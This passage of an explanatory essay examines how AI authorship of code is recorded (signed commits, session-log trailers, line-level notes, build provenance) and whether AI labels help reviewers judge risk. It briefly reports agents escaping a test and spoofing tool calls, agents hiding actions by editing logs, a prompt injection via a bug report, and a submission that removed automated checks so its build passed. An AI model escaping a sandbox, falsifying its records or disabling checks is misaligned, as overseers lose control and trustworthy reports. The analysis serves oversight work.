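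The account record stays on GitHub, whereas a signature is stored in the commit and copied with it. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the whole commit, including the code, the author's name and the message with its trailers. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if a single character of the commit has changed. The check can therefore detect later edits to a trailer, but a person can still type a false trailer and sign it.

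Copilot's cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the "Verified" badge now gives confidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. Before the change, the agent couldn't work in repositories that require signed commits, and safnet had to switch off that requirement to accept its work. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says a bot's commit is verified this way only if the request comes from the authenticated bot and contains no custom author details, so copying the bot's name is no longer enough to pass a commit off as the bot's.

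Anyone who relies on a signature must trust the signer to keep the private key secret and the platform to match keys to accounts correctly. GitHub keeps a commit's "Verified" status even after the key's owner revokes the key, so commits that a thief signed before the revocation still appear as verified.

Signatures are fairly common, but most reveal little about individual authors. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined almost 5.9 billion commits in the World of Code archive and found signatures on 17.59%. Many come from GitHub, which uses its own key to sign commits people make through its website. Two shared platform keys account for 95.9% of links between authors and keys, and only 0.74% of authors have signed with a personal key. Even a personal signature doesn't distinguish the developer's work from an agent's. If a developer has set Git to sign automatically, commits an agent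 makes on the same computer will normally carry the developer's signature.

### Linking a commit to the agent's session

A signature can identify the agent but doesn't show what the agent did. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* describes a feature, introduced in March 2026, that adds an "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer to each of the agent's commits. The trailer links to the full session log, so a reviewer can see why Copilot made a change. GitHub also lists the person who set the task as co-author.

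Now that the agent signs its commits, nobody can change the link without breaking the signature. But the signature doesn't cover the log that the link leads to, so readers have to trust GitHub to preserve the log unaltered. Readers also need to be able to open the log. Robbes and colleagues found that Codex's pull requests link to detailed session records that outsiders can't open, because the links require a login to OpenAI's servers.

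Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a stronger connection between a commit and the session logs behind it. They work at JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases. In their design, a recorder collects the log of each session that contributed to a commit. After the commit is made, the recorder signs a statement that identifies the commit and lists a digest of each log, a short fingerprint calculated from the log's contents. If anyone alters a log, it no longer matches its digest. An automated check can then block any commit whose statement is missing or whose logs don't match their digests.

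The recorder has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. Kainan and Hershman cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators found "tool-call spoofing" in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Even with a trustworthy recorder, a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is complete. Any session the recorder didn't capture is missing from it, which is why Kainan and Hershman insist that "absence is not a pass". They describe the design but don't report using it in practice.

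A link to a session also doesn't mean the agent wrote the code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers use Entire, a tool that logs sessions and links them to commits. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. But in 25%, people wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as understanding code or debugging. A rule that treated every commit with a session link as AI-written would mislabel the commits from those sessions.

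### Recording who wrote each line

Line-level records can separate these cases. After each edit by an agent, Git AI, an open-source Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, marks the lines the agent wrote. If the developer edits a file between the agent's runs, Git AI marks the changed lines as human. When the developer commits the code, it saves the results in a Git note, which is text attached to a commit without changing it. The note maps ranges of lines to agent sessions. This is much more precise than a detector because the agents report their own edits.

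However, the note is separate from the commit, so the commit's signature doesn't cover it. Somebody with permission to change the notes could reassign lines without invalidating the signature. Most reviewers may also never see the notes. According to older Git AI documentation, GitLab displays them on its website but GitHub doesn't.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for exchanging such records between tools. It labels each range of lines "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The draft has no field for a signature, and it lets each tool decide where to store the records and what to do when developers merge or rewrite commits. Without a separate signature, a record in this format is a detailed disclosure that anyone with access could edit.

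Some evidence suggests that line-level records are accurate when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Entire's records count an agent's code as discarded if the developer deletes it, but the developer might have moved or rewritten it elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 such deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in any form, in four it reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code was somewhat similar. The audit covered only this kind of error, among developers who had chosen to publish their logs.

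### Signed build records

Most users receive a finished program rather than its source code, so security engineers have developed signed records of how a program was made. in-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step in that process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines security levels and a build record that names the source code and the system that built the program.

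Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* shows how to add AI use to the build record. The build system copies the "Assisted-by" trailers from the commits into the record and signs it. The signature ties the record to a particular automated workflow and commit, so an attacker can't forge the record by editing a commit message.

The example script ignores "Co-authored-by" lines, so it would leave out false ones like those VS Code added by mistake. But it doesn't check whether an "Assisted-by" trailer is true, so a false one would enter the signed record unchanged. If it finds no "Assisted-by" trailers in the commits, it writes an empty list, which a reader could easily mistake for signed evidence that no AI was involved. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) similarly warns against automatically treating such attestations as proof of human authority.

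SLSA's *Source* covers the stage before the build. From its second level up, the platform that hosts the code must issue signed records of who changed a protected branch, when, and which controls the platform enforced. The fourth level requires two trusted people to agree to each change. If a project's maintainers mainly want to know whether anyone reviewed the code, this could be more useful than a record of authorship. But the platform identifies people by their accounts, so one of them could have an agent click "approve" without the record showing it.

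### An agent's commit, ten edits and a squash

Suppose Copilot's cloud agent writes 120 lines and submits them in a signed commit, A. A developer changes ten of those lines in an unsigned commit, B. A maintainer then uses GitHub to squash both into a single commit, C.

| Record | Before the squash | On commit C |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature | Covers everything in A | Gone, with GitHub's signature in its place |
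| Link to the session log | In A's message | Kept only if C's message includes it |
| Git AI's notes, if in use | 120 lines by the agent in A, ten by the developer in B | 110 lines by the agent and ten by the developer, if Git AI can process the squash |
| Build record | None | Names C and any "Assisted-by" trailers left in its message |

Commit C gets a "Verified" badge although nobody signed B. In *(Un)signed commits*, Mergify, a company that automates merging, says it reported this to GitHub as a possible security bug. A project could require signed commits and still accept unsigned ones through a squash. GitHub replied that squashing produces a single commit "signed with GitHub's key", which it considered no less verified than one signed by a user. The badge on C therefore shows that GitHub created the commit, but it isn't evidence of who wrote the 120 lines.

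The evidence about A may still exist on GitHub, which normally keeps the original commits on the pull request's page. Somebody could check the agent's signature there and compare A with C to find the 110 unchanged lines. Someone with only a copy of the main branch can't do this. The line-level notes may also be lost, because Git AI needs the state of the repository before and after the squash to rebuild them.

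Whether the agent's signature survives can depend on how the project merges commits. An ordinary merge keeps the signature because it leaves A and B in the project's history. GitHub's third option, "rebase and merge", creates modified copies of the commits without verified signatures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that copying code or moving single commits between branches can separate a trailer from the code it described.

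### Why nobody can sign for the absence of AI

A valid signature from Copilot's agent is strong evidence that the agent made the commit. It doesn't quite prove that the agent wrote the code, since a developer could give it a finished function to commit, but this would normally be visible in the session log.

No signature can prove that code was written without AI. A developer can ask a chatbot in a browser for a function, paste it into the editor, and sign the commit with their own key. The signature and the account are both genuine, but the software calculates the signature from the finished commit, which is the same whether the developer composed the function, pasted it or copied it from a phone. One reliable record is enough to prove that AI was used, but proving that it wasn't would require a complete record of everything the developer consulted.

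Line-level tools have the same problem. Git AI marks edits that developers make themselves as human, so it would probably attribute the pasted function to the developer. Agent Trace's "unknown" category would be more accurate for any line that no agent has reported.

Storing provenance records more securely doesn't make them truthful. Santos (2026), in *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution*, describes a system that publishes fingerprints of prompts and edits on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single operator can quietly rewrite. The ledger shows when a record existed, in what order records arrived and which key submitted them. But Santos stresses that it can't show that a record is truthful, because the record's owner can invent the prompt and the edit before publishing their fingerprints.

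Some developers of authorship tools try to observe the writing process. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, used keystroke timing to distinguish people composing text from people copying it. People tend to slow down at complex passages much more when composing than when copying. On data from 4,971 writers, the method had a ROC AUC of 0.83, so given one composer and one copyist, it would rank them in the wrong order about one time in six. The result is useful as a clue but far too inaccurate to certify human authorship, and someone who knew about the test could pause deliberately while copying. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company in this field.

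### Companies and strangers

A company that controls every tool and machine can get much closer to showing that AI was not used. It can install Git AI on all its computers through its device-management software, block other AI services, and refuse commits without a complete record. Kainan and Hershman point out that GitHub lets a change through if a required check's status is "skipped" or "neutral", so the check has to fail when a record is missing.

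The company also has to cover every approved tool. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a Cursor dashboard that calculates what share of committed lines AI wrote, but it works only within Cursor's product. If every approved tool were covered, a missing AI record would at least mean that no monitored tool wrote the code. An employee could still copy code from a personal phone, but the company knows who its employees are and can discipline those who break its rules.

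An open-source project that accepts work from strangers can't install anything on their machines. If it asks for session logs, a contributor can leave out a session or edit the log before signing it, and the signature proves only that the contributor vouched for that version. The project can rely more on records from a third party, such as GitHub's signature on Copilot's work. It could require contributors to use agents that sign their commits. Honest contributors might comply, but others could still submit an agent's code as their own.

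Such a project can get reliable "AI" labels on some of its AI-made work. These are most useful where the project merges a trusted bot's updates without review, because an attacker who copies the bot's name can't copy its signature. SLSA allows this kind of exception for a "trusted robot", defined as authorised automation whose identity and code no single person can alter. It gives Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating software dependencies, as an example.

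### Standards for agent identity

Engineers are also working on standards to identify the agents themselves. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of this work, describes C2PA, a standard for signed records embedded in digital files. Each record states which AI model produced or changed the file and lists later edits. The survey also describes how SLSA and Sigstore, a free signing service, can document a model's training and deployment.

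These standards can show where an agent came from and how its developers built it, but not whether it is doing what its user wants. Suppose text hidden in a bug report tricks Copilot's agent into adding a security hole. The agent's signature on that commit would still be valid, so a project that gave verified agents lighter review might miss the hole.

Identity standards don't necessarily connect an agent to its code either. Kainan and Hershman discuss TRACE, a draft standard whose records identify the model and the policy it ran under, and include a fingerprint of its tool use. Each record describes one run of an agent but doesn't link that run to the commit it produced.

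### Few projects keep these records

Adoption seems to be at an early stage, except for ordinary commit signatures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined two collections of public session logs, from Entire and a similar tool, SpecStory, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. AIDev lists agents' pull requests in about 70 times as many repositories. Its data and the session logs cover different periods and tools, but the gap is large enough to suggest that few projects publish such logs. About 16% of the sessions in Baumann and colleagues' collection came from Entire's own repository.

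The Agent Trace format has influential supporters. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cursor, Cloudflare, Vercel, Git AI and Google's Jules among them. But in April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported only "early interest" from teams and rated the format "Assess". Six months later, Kainan and Hershman still saw no widely adopted standard for recording agents' work. Santos's blockchain system had 14 records on a public test network.

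### Privacy and storage

The most informative records are also the most sensitive, because a session log can contain passwords, customers' details and unfinished ideas as well as prompts. Before releasing their collection of logs, Baumann and colleagues ran software to remove names, email addresses, access keys and other private data, even though the developers had already made the logs public. Git AI keeps the sessions outside the repository and stores only links to them in the notes. This limits exposure, but outsiders can't read the sessions unless somebody gives them access.

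Logs take up space too. Baumann and colleagues' collection averages about 640 logged events per session. Git AI recommends a separate hosted store for large teams, because hundreds of developers writing to the same set of notes can interfere with each other. GitHub's *About web commit signing* explains that large installations can switch off permanent records of signature verification to save disk space. Santos estimates that publishing 10,000 fingerprints on a blockchain would cost only $18 to $35, but the system also publishes the prompts and edits. Nobody can reliably withdraw these afterwards, so a project would have to check them for secrets before publishing.

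Privacy can also conflict with verification. Removing a customer's name from a log changes its digest, so the log no longer matches a statement the recorder signed earlier. Kainan and Hershman see it as an advantage that the signed statement remains after a company has to delete the log. The statement would still name the agent, the model and the person responsible, but nobody could check those details against the log.

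## Does knowing that AI made a change tell a reviewer how risky it is?

Even a perfectly accurate label would help a maintainer choose what to review only if AI-made changes cause problems more or less often than similar human changes. Similar changes are hard to find because agents and people often work on different tasks, in different projects, and submit changes of different sizes. Any of these differences could make agents' work look safer or riskier than it is. Researchers also rarely observe defects directly, so they count later fixes, reverts (changes that undo an earlier change), warnings from security scanners, and churn, which is how much new code developers soon rewrite.

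### Security alerts and later edits

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for code comments that credit an AI tool, most often ChatGPT, and found 19,816 files from 12,749 commits. They matched each file with two human-written files from the same repository, in the same language and of similar size where possible. They then ran CodeQL, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code.

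The AI files had 0.93 high-severity security alerts per thousand lines, twice the 0.46 in the human files. An alert isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and the AI files had slightly fewer critical alerts. The gap varies greatly between languages.

| Language | High-severity alerts per 1,000 lines, AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4.02 | 1.14 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Python | 0.55 | 0.45 |
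| Java | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| TypeScript | 0.08 | 0.79 |

In JavaScript, AI files had over three times as many alerts as human files, but in TypeScript they had about a tenth as many. TypeScript is JavaScript with added type declarations, so AI's coding ability is unlikely to differ that much between the two. The kinds of project and file in each group probably explain much of the difference. The number of alerts also varied more by language than by label. AI files in JavaScript had about 50 times as many alerts as AI files in TypeScript.

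Mao and colleagues also found that developers edited 2.0% of the AI files and 0.3% of the human files within 90 days, while reverts were extremely rare in both groups. The comparison is weak because the researchers did not match the files by author or task. The human files also came from larger commits, which changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI files. Some of those larger commits may have been bulk imports, which developers have little reason to edit soon afterwards.

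The way they found AI code could also have affected the result. Some developers surveyed by Kashif and colleagues mark AI-generated code because they plan to check it again. A comment crediting ChatGPT could therefore predict later edits even if the code is no worse than usual.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks quality and security problems in labelled AI commits but has no human commits for comparison, so it can't show whether AI work is riskier.

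### Do agents' changes need more fixes?

Studies of coding agents disagree. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises the main results. Xia and Miller followed lines of code in 182 repositories and found that developers replaced agents' lines about as often as human ones, but changed agents' lines to fix defects at about 1.5 times the rate for human lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, in 218 repositories, the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. If 10% of human pull requests needed such a fix, about 15% of agents' would.

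Popescu and colleagues found that lines of code written by humans survived longer than lines written by any agent they studied. In a separate study from the one on attribution, Kraishan found less churn in code by Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor than in human code, and about the same in code by Codex and Devin.

Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement comes from the methods by analysing the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways. The lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset. Almost none of the analyses found that developers changed code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, sooner than they changed human code. The few that did used a tracking method that was wrong about most of the changes it reported.

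For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result across repositories depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. When they did, developers changed Devin's lines sooner in 15 of 22 analyses. But a single commit often changes many lines in the same project, so those lines aren't independent. After the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses still showed a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Comparisons within repositories showed no difference.

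The team's earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026), had found that developers changed agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same repository. Rahman and colleagues describe two choices that could have distorted its results:

- **Third-party and generated files:** These contained 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When the researchers included them and counted every line equally, the share of human lines that later changed rose from 30% to 50%.
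- **Keywords:** The researchers sorted later commits by purpose, using words in their messages. If they searched for "auth" anywhere in a word, it matched "Co-authored-by". Preventive work then seemed much more common on agents' code (29.7% of changes) than on human code (18.8%), partly because of the label itself.

Xia and Miller's finding about defect fixes also depends on how researchers classify commits. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, changing the classification method changed the result.

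Combining projects can hide differences too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories. Overall, 60.1% of the pull requests made with agents changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the human ones. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, however, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high for pull requests made with agents. Changing tests isn't a measure of risk, but combining projects could hide or exaggerate a difference in defects in the same way.

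Comparing code within projects and adjusting for size doesn't make the tasks equal. If developers give agents easier work, as Gao and colleagues suspect, agents' code could last longer for that reason alone. Agents' changes may need somewhat more fixes, but the evidence doesn't establish a general difference that a reviewer could rely on.

### Reverts and churn

In their census of open-source commits, Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's labelled commits, 32% lower than the rate for human commits. This could mean that Claude's work is safer, that it gets easier tasks, or that developers who keep the label check its work more carefully.

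*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Over the whole study, the share of pull requests with the company's AI label rose from almost zero to about 90%.

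The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which suggests that the company didn't have to undo a growing proportion of its changes. He and colleagues also report that AI-labelled pull requests were about six percentage points less likely to revert earlier work. This doesn't mean that developers reverted AI work less often.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request was merged. The pull request's author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The test is rough because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the original pull request.

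The study's comparisons of individual pull requests control for the author, the month and the size of the change, so differences in developers' experience are unlikely to explain those results, but differences between tasks still could. The researchers warn that safer changes may be more likely to get the label. Reverts count only the problems that somebody noticed, and the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The study is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it could easily have missed a gradual decline.

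In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared project-wide code churn in 151 repositories before and after developers first mentioned using ChatGPT or Copilot, which they treated as the start of AI use. They found no general increase. By contrast, a widely reported analysis by GitClear, a company that measures programming activity, had linked AI to more rewriting of recent code and lower quality.

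Comparing a project with its own past controls for lasting differences between projects in size, subject and habits. But some developers had probably used AI before anyone mentioned it, which would make the two periods harder to tell apart. A small amount of AI code would also have little effect on a project's total churn. The researchers chose the repositories in February 2024, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

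### When the "human" group contains AI work

Nearly all these comparisons count unlabelled work as human. Rahman and colleagues checked 200 of AIDev's "human" pull requests and estimated that 5.5% showed signs of AI and another 21% came from ordinary automation bots. The bots had little effect on the line-level analysis because they wrote very few lines. AI use that leaves no trace is a bigger problem because nobody can count it.

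If unlabelled AI work is as risky as labelled AI work, it narrows the measured gap by a predictable amount. Suppose AI-made changes are r times as likely to cause a problem as human ones, and c is the share of the "human" group that AI really made. Researchers would then measure:

measured ratio = r ÷ (1 − c + c × r)

If AI-made changes are twice as risky as human-made ones, and 5.5% of the changes counted as human are AI-made, the measured risk ratio is 1.90, close to the true ratio of 2. If hidden AI work makes up 30% of that group, the measured ratio falls to 1.54, and at 50% it falls to 1.33.

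The bias can also go the other way, because people who hide AI use may be less careful. Suppose 10% of truly human changes and 10% of labelled AI changes need a fix, but 20% of unlabelled AI changes do. If unlabelled AI changes make up 30% of the group counted as human, 13% of that group will need a fix. Labelled AI changes will then seem to need fixes 23% less often than human changes, although the true rate is 10% for both. This effect could explain part of the lower revert rate for Claude Code's signed commits.

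### Size, files and the submitter's record

Other information about a change can be useful even when its author is known to be an AI. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests by agents. They trained a model to predict which fifth would attract the most reviews and comments, using only what a maintainer can see when a pull request is submitted, such as its size, file types and description.

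The model's ROC AUC was 0.96 on pull requests submitted later than those in its training data and 0.83 on unfamiliar repositories. Size alone had an AUC of 0.93 in the first test but only 0.65 in the second, so a fixed size limit may not transfer well from one project to another. If maintainers closely reviewed the top-scoring 20% of pull requests, they would cover 69% of the most demanding ones, compared with about 20% if they picked the same number at random.

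Review effort doesn't always match risk, though. Reviewers may leave no comments on a dangerous one-line change because they don't see the problem, yet argue at length about naming in a harmless one.

Predictions are weaker when the outcome is whether maintainers accept a pull request. The best model in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) had an F1 of 0.958, but maintainers merged about 92% of the pull requests, so always predicting "merged" gave an F1 of 0.957. The model's ROC AUC, which the high merge rate doesn't inflate, was 0.68. Its mistakes were similar for agents' and people's pull requests, and Pansuriya and colleagues conclude that authorship alone shouldn't decide whether a change is treated as risky.

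A submitter's record may help reviewers judge risk, but studies of merging can exaggerate how much. Yoshioka and colleagues found that facts about the submitter accounted for 69% of their model's explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agents'. One of those facts, whether the same account opened and merged the pull request, was very strongly associated with merging. People who can merge their own work usually do, so these merges are weak evidence that the work is safe. Reviewers can also give a record too much weight, as the engineers at Microsoft did when they rated identical code higher under a senior job title.

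None of these predictors measures how much harm a mistake would do. In a hypothetical project, 2% of AI-made changes and 1% of human ones contain a serious fault. If an AI edits a help page, where a fault would take an hour to fix, the expected loss is 0.02 hours. If a person edits the payment system, where a fault would take 500 hours to fix, the expected loss is five hours. The person's change deserves far more attention, even though it is half as likely to be faulty.

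### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* reports on a search of 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels called them slop or something similar. The search found 1,786 in 76 repositories, with two projects accounting for 42% of them. Maintainers merged only 11.

Disclosure would have been a poor way to find these pull requests, because only 13.9% of them disclosed AI use at the start and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Size would not have worked well either. A few of the flagged pull requests were enormous, but the median one had one commit and changed two files, the same medians as in a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools.

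Maintainers gave several reasons that a project can check without knowing who wrote the code: duplicates of other pull requests (76 cases), too little evidence of testing (67), incorrect fixes (64) and failed builds (42). In 82 cases they cited the author's profile, such as a new account that had opened many pull requests in a short time. They mentioned an AI signature in only seven. However, they closed or flagged 117 pull requests for looking AI-generated, so suspicion of AI did affect some decisions.

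The study can't show what share of AI-made pull requests are this bad, because maintainers don't call equally poor human work "slop" and some contributors protested that they had used no AI. The study does suggest that ordinary checks could catch some unwanted submissions whether or not contributors disclose AI use. The share they would catch is unknown because maintainers often gave no reason for their decision.

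### When nearly every change has the label

Even a perfectly accurate label becomes less useful as AI makes more of the changes. If c stands for the share of all changes that AI makes, the formula for hidden AI work also gives the risk of a labelled change compared with the average change. The table assumes AI-made changes are twice as risky as human ones.

| Share of changes made by AI | Risk of a labelled change, compared with the average |
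|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times |
| 90% | 1.05 times |

If 10% of changes carry the label, they form a small group with clearly higher risk, but if 90% carry it, the labelled changes would be only 5% riskier than a random selection.

The company studied by He and colleagues had reached this point by April 2026. It could still have given lighter review to the unlabelled tenth of its pull requests, but that would have saved at most a tenth of the review work. AI-labelled pull requests were also less likely to be reverts, so the unlabelled group probably contains a disproportionate number of reverts, and a missing label may partly indicate the type of task.

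Most open-source projects are probably further than companies from labelling almost every change as AI-made. In March 2026, labelled AI commits were still under 7% of activity in the projects where Khosravani and Mockus found any. A label could therefore still help reviewers tell changes apart in an open-source project after almost every change inside a company carries one.

### More useful details than "AI"

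When nearly every change is AI-made, a label needs to include more detail about how AI made it. The model or tool is an obvious detail to add, but it may not stay useful for long. *Will It Survive?* found that developers changed the supervised agents' lines at a 24% lower rate than human lines, with no clear difference for Devin's lines. But among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards, Devin's code also lasted longer than human code, so a rule based on an agent's past results could soon be out of date.

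The task seems a more promising guide to risk. In Dao and colleagues' data, maintainers merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests within a minute. These tended to be small and narrow, and 7.1% of them touched critical configuration files, compared with 18.4% of the rest. Pull requests with a stated plan were also less likely to be abandoned after feedback. A reviewer would learn much more from a label such as "AI, dependency update" or "AI, new login system" than from "AI" alone, and a project could check the description against the changed files.

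An agent's permissions could affect risk because an agent that can edit a project's safeguards can make its own work look safe. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* describes a submission that removed the configuration for a project's automated checks so the build would pass. Reviewers would find it useful to know whether an agent could change the tests, reach the internet or use publishing keys. The studies above don't compare agents with different permissions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

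A record of which tests ran is also more informative than the label if it includes who wrote them, since agents may write tests that miss part of the code. In pull requests that changed only tests, Milanese and colleagues found that those made with agents covered 11 percentage points less of the code they exercised, although this result comes from just 11 repositories. A reviewer can learn more from a test that existed before the change, or from a new one that fails on the old code and passes on the new, than from a note that "all tests pass".

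## How much does routing by label help when labels are incomplete?

Routing by label is worthwhile only if it sends more defects to close review than a simpler rule would. A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows how much a project could gain and how it could end up worse off.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes. AI made 500 of them, and 50 of those (10%) contain a defect. People made the other 500, and 25 of those (5%) contain a defect. A close review catches 80% of defects and a light review catches 40%. The maintainers have time for 500 close reviews and give every other change a light one.

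Light review of everything would catch 40% of the 75 defects, which is 30. Close review catches another 40% of the defects in the changes that get it, so:

defects caught = 30 + 0.4 × (defects in closely reviewed changes)

If the maintainers closely review 500 changes chosen at random, those changes will contain about half the defects (37.5), and the maintainers will catch 30 + 15 = 45 defects in total. If every AI-made change is labeled correctly, they can closely review all 500 of those instead, which contain 50 defects, and catch 30 + 20 = 50 in total. Even perfect labels only raise the share of defects caught from 60% to 67%.

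Now suppose that only 200 of the AI-made changes are labelled. The maintainers review those closely and spread the remaining 300 close reviews at random over the other 800 changes. The labelled changes contain 20 defects. The other 800 contain 55, and the random reviews cover three-eighths of them on average, or 20.625. Close review therefore covers 40.625 defects in total, and the maintainers catch 30 + 0.4 × 40.625, or 46.25.

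So labels on 40% of the AI-made changes bring only a quarter of the benefit of perfect labels, and labels on half of them bring a third. If r is the recall, the gain over random choice is 5r ÷ (2 − r) defects. With the 3.5% recall that Russell and colleagues' newspaper audit implied, the gain would be less than a tenth of a defect.

False labels reduce the gain further. If 100 human changes also carried an AI label, as some commits did after the VS Code update, the maintainers would catch 45.7 defects instead of 46.25.

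### When the careful people label their work

So far, the labelled changes have been typical of AI-made work. But a developer who hasn't read an agent's code has more reason not to disclose its use than one who has checked the code thoroughly and has little to fear from a close review. Economists call this kind of problem adverse selection. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) compares undisclosed AI use in research to the problem George Akerlof described in 1970, in which buyers know less than sellers about the quality of the goods. The paper cites a finding that revealing AI help lowered a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, which discourages disclosure.

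Suppose the 200 labelled changes were made carefully and have a defect rate of 2.5%, while the 300 hidden ones were made carelessly and have a rate of 15%. AI-made changes still contain 50 defects, but only five are in labelled changes. The 800 unlabelled changes contain 70, and the 300 random reviews cover 26.25 of those, bringing the total covered to 31.25. The maintainers catch 30 + 0.4 × 31.25, or 42.5 defects, fewer than if they had ignored the labels.

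Selection could also work the other way. Kashif and colleagues found that developers often don't declare AI code they have heavily revised. If the labelled changes have a defect rate of 17.5% and the unlabelled AI changes are as safe as human work, at 5%, the 200 labels help as much as perfect ones.

| AI-made changes with labels | Defect rate of labelled changes | Defects in closely reviewed changes | Defects caught |
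|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | – | 37.5 | 45 |
| All 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| 200 typical ones | 10% | 40.6 | 46.25 |
| 200 careful ones | 2.5% | 31.25 | 42.5 |
| 200 careless ones | 17.5% | 50 | 50 |

Recall is 40% in each of the last three rows, so a project can't judge from recall alone whether its labels are useful. Reviewing labelled changes first beats choosing at random only if they are riskier than the average change, which here means a defect rate above 7.5%. At 7.5%, labelled AI changes would still be 50% riskier than human ones, but the label would be useless for routing because unlabelled AI changes would be even riskier.

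No study has measured this selection directly.

### What drives the result

The benefit of perfect labels is proportional to the gap between the two defect rates. If AI-made changes had a defect rate of 6% instead of 10%, perfect labels would help catch only one more defect than random choice, rather than five more. Evidence from real projects doesn't establish a general gap of any particular size.

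The benefit is also proportional to the difference between how many defects close and light review catch. The model assumes that close review catches twice as many, but none of the experiments on labelled code established that a label makes reviewers find more defects. If reviewers only spend longer on labelled code, or trust its author less, the benefit disappears.

The gain from routing also depends on light review staying as good as it was. In the case with 200 typical labels, changes that get light review contain 34.4 defects. If reviewers relax because those changes have no AI label, and catch 36% of the defects instead of 40%, they miss about 1.4 more defects. That is more than the gain of 1.25, so the partial labels become harmful overall.

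Finally, the model counts all defects equally, although some do far more harm than others.

### Disclosure as a guide to effort

Supporters of disclosure mostly want it to give reviewers context. Mitchell Hashimoto, the creator of the Ghostty terminal, told SpecStory in *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that he used to get one bad pull request every six months and now gets one about every other week. He had often spent time on submissions that looked fine at first but turned out to be flawed when he reviewed them. Ghostty's disclosure rule is meant to help maintainers judge "how much attention to give a PR" before they start reviewing it.

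Labels in commits are useful beyond a single review. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) prefers commit trailers to a pull request note because software can read them and they stay with the code. The post quotes the developer Xe Iaso, who points out that trailers also show over time which AI tools cause the most problems. The model doesn't include that benefit, which could be larger than the gain from routing.

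To be useful for routing, disclosure must cover a reasonably large share of AI-generated changes, and the labelled changes must be riskier than average. A project that only announces a rule can't assume either. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how often contributors comply with disclosure rules. Somewhat encouragingly, a study by Chen and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that repositories with explicit AI policies had more disclosure and richer discussion in reviews. But more disclosure helps with routing only if careless contributors also disclose.

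### Judging the change and the person

In *AI disclosures provide no value* (2026), open-source developer Sean McArthur (seanmonstar) rejects disclosure altogether. McArthur finds AI-generated submissions easy to recognise by their style and length. When a contributor answered a hard question by passing on Claude's opinion that there was no risk, the argument was weak with or without the disclosure. Instead of disclosures, McArthur trusts "a reputation; previous good work".

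AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a policy that projects can copy, sets rules based on a similar view. Contributors may use any tools in private, but they must write every description and reply themselves, understand each line and take responsibility for it. They may not add notes about AI tools, and the project may automatically close a submission that has one. Maintainers may also close anything they believe AI generated, without proof or explanation.

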